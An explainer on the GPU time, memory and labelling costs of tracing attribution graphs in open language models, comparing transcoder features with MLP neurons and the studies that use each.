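Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Google Colab, a service for running code in a browser, offers a suitable GPU for free, an Nvidia T4 with 15 GB. The machine with the T4 has 12.7 GB of RAM, less than half the size of the smaller Gemma 2 CLT's decoders, so the decoders have to stay on disk.

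Whether a graph fits on one GPU depends on more than the size of the model. The demonstration notebook for Llama 3.2 1B needs a local GPU and doesn't run on Colab, although the model is about half the size of Gemma 2 2B. The documentation gives no reason, but larger transcoders could explain it.

The 40 GB recommendation fits the largest model in the paper, Qwen3-14B, which takes up about 30 GB at 16-bit precision and leaves about 10 GB for encoders and gradients. The newer documentation also lists a CLT for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, and PLTs for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but it gives no memory requirement for either. By the sizes in the table, the 27B model and the encoders of its narrow PLTs would take up 65 GB, leaving about 15 GB free on one 80 GB H100. The wide PLTs would fit only if the software loaded their encoders one layer at a time, at 2.8 GB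 per layer.

Gemma 3 also requires a different backend, the part of the library that runs the language model and reads its activations. The default backend, TransformerLens, supports only models that its developers have implemented. The alternative, NNSight, works with most models on Hugging Face, but it is slower and uses memory less efficiently. As of the November 2025 paper, it also couldn't offload parts of the model during tracing. The largest models currently depend on NNSight, and efficiency matters most for them.

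The only published time for generating a graph seems to be in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, where Lin (2025) writes that Neuronpedia users get their graph "a few seconds later". At the time, Neuronpedia traced only Gemma 2 2B, using PLTs. Lin doesn't name the GPU or give the prompt length.

The FLOP formula gives a similar answer. With the default limit of 7,500 features, a 64-token prompt and 2 billion parameters, full backward passes take

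$$2 \times (2 \times 10^{9}) \times 64 \times 7{,}500 \approx 1.9 \times 10^{15} \ \text{FLOPs}$$

or about 4 seconds on an H100 at half of peak speed. On a T4, whose 16-bit peak is about 65 trillion operations per second, the same graph would take about a minute. The agreement with Lin's remark is weak evidence, because real software skips part of each pass but also runs below half of peak.

By the same formula, a 64-token graph on an H100 would take about 27 seconds for a 14B model and 52 seconds for a 27B model. A 1,000-token graph would take about 7 minutes for the 14B model and 14 minutes for the 27B model. These times exclude any slowdown from NNSight and the time to read from disk, which could add more than half a minute per prompt for the wide 27B PLTs.

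### Neuronpedia's service

Neuronpedia lets people make graphs without their own GPU. Users type in a prompt, and the site computes the graph, stores it and shows it with a label for each feature. By mid-June 2025, about two weeks after the launch, users had generated almost 5,000 graphs, according to Lin. Lindsey and colleagues report over 7,000 by August in their joint post. If each graph took five seconds, all 7,000 used about 10 GPU-hours, compared with the roughly 210 that Anthropic estimates for training one CLT on Gemma 2 2B.

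Labelling features also takes compute, but only once per feature. Neuronpedia used a language model to write new labels for the roughly 164,000 PLT features in layers 16 to 25 of Gemma 2 2B. If the labelling model had 8 billion parameters and processed 2,000 tokens per feature, this would have taken about 3 H100-hours, or about a third as much compute as the first 7,000 graphs. The actual model and prompt length may have been quite different.

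Neuronpedia limits prompt length more tightly than the circuit-tracer library does. When it added Qwen3-4B in August 2025, Lin announced a maximum of 64 tokens, or around 50 English words, because of memory constraints. Version 0.2 of circuit-tracer had just improved memory use, and Neuronpedia planned to raise the limit after adopting and benchmarking the improvements.

It is unclear whether the limit is still 64 tokens. No later headline on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announces a change. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduces graphs with attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B but mentions neither a token limit nor a running time.

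Graphs of long prompts are also hard to display. In August 2025 Neuronpedia added a scrollable view for prompts of more than 16 tokens, because the nodes were too crowded to select. Lin expected prompts with hundreds or thousands of tokens to need several more interface changes.

Users can also make graphs through Neuronpedia's API. Neuronpedia limits usage so that no single user can overload the service, but in June 2025 it offered researchers a higher limit, free for a fixed period. Researchers running a large study would probably still use their own GPU, where they can choose the model, the transcoder and the number of traced nodes.

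EleutherAI has published a separate tracing library, Attribute, which supports CLTs. Hanna and colleagues describe it as contemporaneous with circuit-tracer, and researchers can check results against it. Lindsey and colleagues mention Attribute but give no time or memory figures for it, so we can't tell from their account which library needs less compute.

### Tracing many prompts

Some newer studies use attribution graphs as data, which means computing them in large numbers. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses them to predict whether code written by a language model is correct. It runs circuit-tracer on a single GPU with the chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B and builds a graph for each step of the code. The settings show what a study of this kind has to give up:

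- The software traces up to 8,192 features per graph, slightly more than the default.
- It uses batches of 64 targets instead of 256, so a full graph takes 128 batches.
- It skips prompts of more than 550 characters, or roughly 140 tokens.

Offloading is switched off, which should make each graph faster to compute. This is possible here because a 2B model with PLTs takes up only about 9 GB.

By the formula, a graph of the maximum size would take about 9 seconds on an H100, so 10,000 of them would take about 26 H100-hours. If the software saved the full matrix at 16-bit precision, each graph would also take up about 0.3 GB, or 3 TB for the whole set. Storage can therefore be as much of a problem as GPU time for a study like this. Pruning the graphs before saving them would make the files much smaller, but the discarded edges might be useful for the prediction.

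The restriction to short prompts also affects the results. Longer code is probably harder for the model to get right, so a study that leaves it out may not show what the graphs look like where checking would help most.

*ADAG* (2026) describes software for tracing whole datasets. It traces MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, but most of its speedups would work for both. It computes the attributions for several layers in one backward pass, runs several prompts at once on each GPU, and divides the dataset among GPUs. It can also split a model that is too large for one GPU across several. It uses PyTorch's built-in hooks instead of nnsight, which suggests that nnsight's slowness isn't specific to circuit-tracer.

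Splitting a dataset across eight GPUs produces the graphs sooner but takes about as many GPU-hours as using one. Batching several short prompts on one GPU can reduce the GPU-hours, because a single short prompt often leaves the GPU partly idle. Batching would also save time when the encoders are offloaded, since the software could read each layer's encoder once and apply it to every prompt in the batch. For the wide PLTs on Gemma 3 27B, a batch of ten prompts would cut the reading time from 35 seconds per prompt to 3.5.

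### Tracing long prompts

The studies that trace many prompts use short ones. Lindsey and colleagues list graphs for thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens as an open problem. They also ask whether a few token positions would dominate such graphs or the computation would be spread over many.

The answer would largely determine whether a fixed limit on traced features can work for such prompts. At 100,000 tokens, the default limit allows only one traced feature per 13 tokens.

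Attention patterns also take a lot of memory at this length. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) notes that the usual methods for analysing them need terabytes of memory beyond 100,000 tokens, because the patterns grow with the square of the prompt length. For a model with 26 layers of 8 heads, like Gemma 2 2B, the full patterns at 100,000 tokens would have about 2 × 10^12 entries, or 4 TB at 16-bit precision. An attribution graph also needs these patterns, because the backward passes run through the frozen attention heads. Software can recompute the patterns layer by layer instead of storing them, but it must repeat this for every batch of targets.

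Rosser and colleagues estimate a sparse mask for each attention head by pruning in stages, without computing the full attention pattern. The mask marks the few connections between tokens that matter. Their method doesn't produce a feature graph, but a researcher might be able to use the masks to choose which positions to trace. If this narrowed 100,000 tokens to 1,000, the default limit would allow an average of 7.5 features per position, though the graph would miss anything that reached the output through the other positions.

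## Circuits built from a model's own neurons: tracing without a trained transcoder

Researchers can avoid training a transcoder by using the model's own MLP neurons as the nodes of the graph. Much like a transcoder feature, a neuron reads from the residual stream, takes a single value, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that value, to the MLP's output. A layer's neurons together produce that output exactly, so there is no reconstruction error. However, far more neurons than features are active on each token, which makes tracing harder.

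### Anthropic's test of thresholded neurons

Ameisen and colleagues included neurons as a baseline when they evaluated their transcoders. They made the neurons sparse by setting every activation below a threshold to zero. They tried a range of thresholds because each is a compromise. A high threshold leaves only a few neurons, which tend to be easier to interpret when they are strongly active, but discards everything the other neurons contribute to the MLP's output.

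CLTs and PLTs both offered a substantially better combination of reconstruction error, L0 and interpretability than the neurons did at any threshold. For the attribution graphs, the researchers set the threshold at the point where neurons scored about as well on the automated interpretability tests as the features of their smallest dictionaries.

But they write that the rest of their method, from building the graph to testing it with interventions, also works with MLP neurons and can "still produce useful insights".

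### Attribution through a neuron

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports much better results with neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues, at the AI research lab Transluce and at Stanford, mainly studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

Part of the improvement came from changing which neurons were used. Earlier studies had often used the entries of the MLP's output vector as their neuron baseline. Arora and colleagues instead used the MLP's hidden neurons, whose contributions are added together to produce that output. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

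The rest came from the attribution method, RelP, which has to handle a nonlinearity that transcoders avoid. In Llama, each neuron takes two readings from the residual stream, *g* and *u*, and its activation is

$$h = g \cdot \sigma(g) \cdot u$$

where σ is a function with values between 0 and 1. RelP freezes σ(*g*) at its value on the prompt, just as Anthropic's method freezes attention patterns and normalisation factors. RelP freezes those too.

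The activation is still a product of two readings, so multiplying each reading by its gradient would count the activation twice. If *g* is 2, σ(*g*) is 0.88 and *u* is 5, the activation is 8.8, but *g* and *u* are each assigned 8.8, for a total of 17.6. RelP therefore halves the gradient through the product. With this correction, the contributions at any layer add up to the output.

A neuron's score is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. The researchers usually use the sum of the five highest logits as the output. One backward pass gives the scores of all neurons at all positions. The researchers compared this method with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several versions of the activations and took ten passes in their tests.

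As in transcoder graphs, the accounting is exact only for the original activations. If *g* changed from 2 to −2, keeping σ(*g*) frozen would give −1.76 for *g*·σ(*g*), but the true value would be −0.24. Arora and colleagues therefore tested their circuits by changing neurons in the original model.

### How many neurons a circuit needs

The main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers measured the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. For each of four sentence types, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others.

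They used two measures:

- Faithfulness is the share of the logit difference that remains when every neuron outside the circuit is set to its average activation. A perfect circuit scores 1.
- Completeness is the share that remains when the neurons in the circuit are set to their averages instead. A perfect circuit scores 0. This measure is unrelated to Anthropic's completeness score, for which higher is better.

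With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, roughly matching SAE features at the same circuit size. With integrated gradients, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. Neurons also came close to SAE features on Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

The comparison did not include transcoders, so it doesn't show that neurons can match them. The task is also narrow, because the sentences of each type share a template. The average activations therefore probably still carry what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, and the 200 neurons then only have to supply the difference between singular and plural. Setting neurons to zero removes the shared information too, and hidden neurons still gave the smallest circuits in that test, so this objection is less serious.

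Arora and colleagues also traced 50 questions about state capitals, keeping every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the output. From the 257 neurons kept for the Dallas question, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that matched the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals, and steering changed the top answer for every group except "state".

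These results are good evidence that small groups of neurons can have recognisable roles. But the researchers chose the steering strength for each group separately, and the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit. They also removed 12 neurons by hand from all their circuits, because those neurons appeared in every dataset and at many positions.

### Why the two results differ

Anthropic selected neurons by activation, while Transluce selected them by their effect on the output. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.01, and another has an activation of 0.2 and a gradient of 5. An activation threshold of 1 would keep the first, which contributes 0.04 to the output, and discard the second, which contributes 1.

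A threshold could also remove neurons with strongly negative activations, which are common in Llama. Thirteen of the 23 neurons in the Dallas circuit had negative activations. It isn't clear whether this affected Anthropic's baseline, because the 18-layer model may use a different kind of neuron.

Arora and colleagues point out that Anthropic didn't report the simplest comparison, which would keep the tracing method the same and replace the CLT with all the neurons, without a threshold. The resulting graph would have no reconstruction errors in its MLP nodes but an enormous number of nodes before pruning.

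The quality measures also differ. Reconstruction error and L0 describe how well a small set of units accounts for the whole MLP output on ordinary text, while faithfulness on subject-verb agreement requires only the part of the output that affects one choice. A few hundred neurons can be enough for that choice even if reconstructing the full output takes thousands. The two findings are therefore compatible. Transcoders give a sparser description of everything an MLP does, but explaining one output may not require one.

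Even a small circuit is not much use if each of its neurons responds to many unrelated things. Transcoder features scored better on Anthropic's automated interpretability tests.

### Training cost against graph size

Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, and nearly all of them are nonzero on every token. Anthropic's largest CLTs had 88 and 235 active features per token, so a neuron graph starts with roughly 2,000 to 5,000 times as many candidate nodes per token.

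The table uses the earlier formula to estimate the compute needed to trace a 50-token prompt on this model. The assumptions are that a CLT would have an L0 of 100, that the output-first method keeps 257 neurons, and that an H100 runs at half its peak speed.

| | All neurons | CLT features | Neurons chosen from the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes to trace | 23 million | 5,000 | 257 |
| FLOPs | 1.8 × 10^19 | 4 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^14 |
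| Time on one H100 | 10 hours | 8 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Edge matrix | 2.1 PB | 0.1 GB | 0.3 MB |

Tracing every neuron is impractical. Starting from the output avoids this, because one backward pass scores all 23 million candidates and only the 257 that remain need their own passes to find their edges.

For comparison, a CLT for this model with 32 features per layer for every unit of width would have 4.2 million features in total. Training it on 500 tokens per feature would take about 3.8 × 10^21 FLOPs, or 2,100 H100-hours. Compared with full neuron graphs at 10 hours per prompt, the CLT would save machine time overall after about 200 prompts. Compared with graphs of neurons chosen from the output, it would never save machine time, because those graphs take no longer to compute than the CLT graphs. Training it would then be worthwhile only if its graphs were better or took people less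 work to read.

Actual running times are longer than the formula suggests. *ADAG*, Transluce's follow-up, reports tracing 10,000 addition prompts on Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four H100s, which is about 24 H100-hours in total, or 8.6 H100-seconds per prompt. The total is still about 1% of the estimated training compute for the CLT. Tracing also needs less memory without a transcoder, and the researchers ran the method on Qwen3 32B.

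The threshold also limits how the graph grows with prompt length. If all scores were positive, at most 200 neurons in a layer could each account for at least 0.5% of the output, however long the prompt. Negative scores can raise this number, but the limit suggests that tracing compute would grow roughly in proportion to prompt length, not with its square.

As with adaptive tracing, the threshold can discard many weak effects that matter together. RelP can also miss a neuron that raises the output along one path and lowers it along another, because the two effects cancel in its score. Anthropic's influence measure ignores signs, so it would keep that neuron.

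A circuit with few nodes can still have many edges. In the subject-verb tests, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness.

Output-first selection works for transcoders too, and circuit-tracer already uses a version of it. The lasting advantage of neurons is that tracing them requires no transcoder training, even for a new version of the model. A team comparing 20 checkpoints from one training run could trace neurons in all of them immediately, but might have to train 20 transcoders to trace features instead.

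A model can also be trained to have simpler circuits, but this is much more expensive. *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. According to the post, such models are extremely expensive to train and deploy, and it is unlikely that anyone could use the method to pretrain frontier models directly.

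### Describing the nodes

Neurons, like transcoder features, need descriptions. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, produced them for every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron, they collected the passages with the most positive activations and those with the most negative, and had a language model write 25 candidate descriptions for each set. A second model predicted the neuron's activations from each description, and they kept the description that gave the most accurate predictions.

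The reported cost of describing the neurons is about $0.046 each, or about $21,000 for the whole model. At the same price per unit, describing the 4.2 million features of the hypothetical CLT would cost about $190,000, though features might cost less because they have only positive activations. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the estimated 2,100 hours of training would cost about $5,000. Even if training took several times as long, describing every feature could cost more than training the transcoder.

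Describing only the 257 neurons in one graph would cost about $12, and later graphs could reuse many of the descriptions.

The descriptions scored slightly better than human ones on Choi and colleagues' prediction test, with an average correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.55. But a general description can leave out what a neuron does on a particular task. Arora and colleagues found a neuron in layer 28 that contributes to the answer in addition problems almost only when the sum ends in 7, but its description mentions years in passages about US presidents.

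Someone also has to work out which nodes belong together. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically, but no method covered all the kinds of groups they needed. *ADAG* groups neurons by which prompt tokens contribute to their activation and which possible outputs they raise or lower. Language models then describe each group and test the descriptions. On eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas circuit, the automatic descriptions scored about the same as an expert's for inputs (0.77 versus 0.78) and better for outputs (0.81 versus 0.65).

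These steps use compute after tracing. With 64 groups, two descriptions per group and 20 candidates per description, a dataset would need 2,560 candidates, and a model would have to score each one. But the groups cover the whole dataset, so this work doesn't have to be repeated for each prompt. The same approach should work for transcoder features, because *ADAG* doesn't depend on a particular tracing method.

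The researchers also tried it on a less familiar problem, a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about taking pills. Switching off a group of 13 neurons, which the software had labelled "pills safety redirect", raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%. The share of incoherent answers also rose, from 5% to 21%, so the group probably does more than its label suggests.
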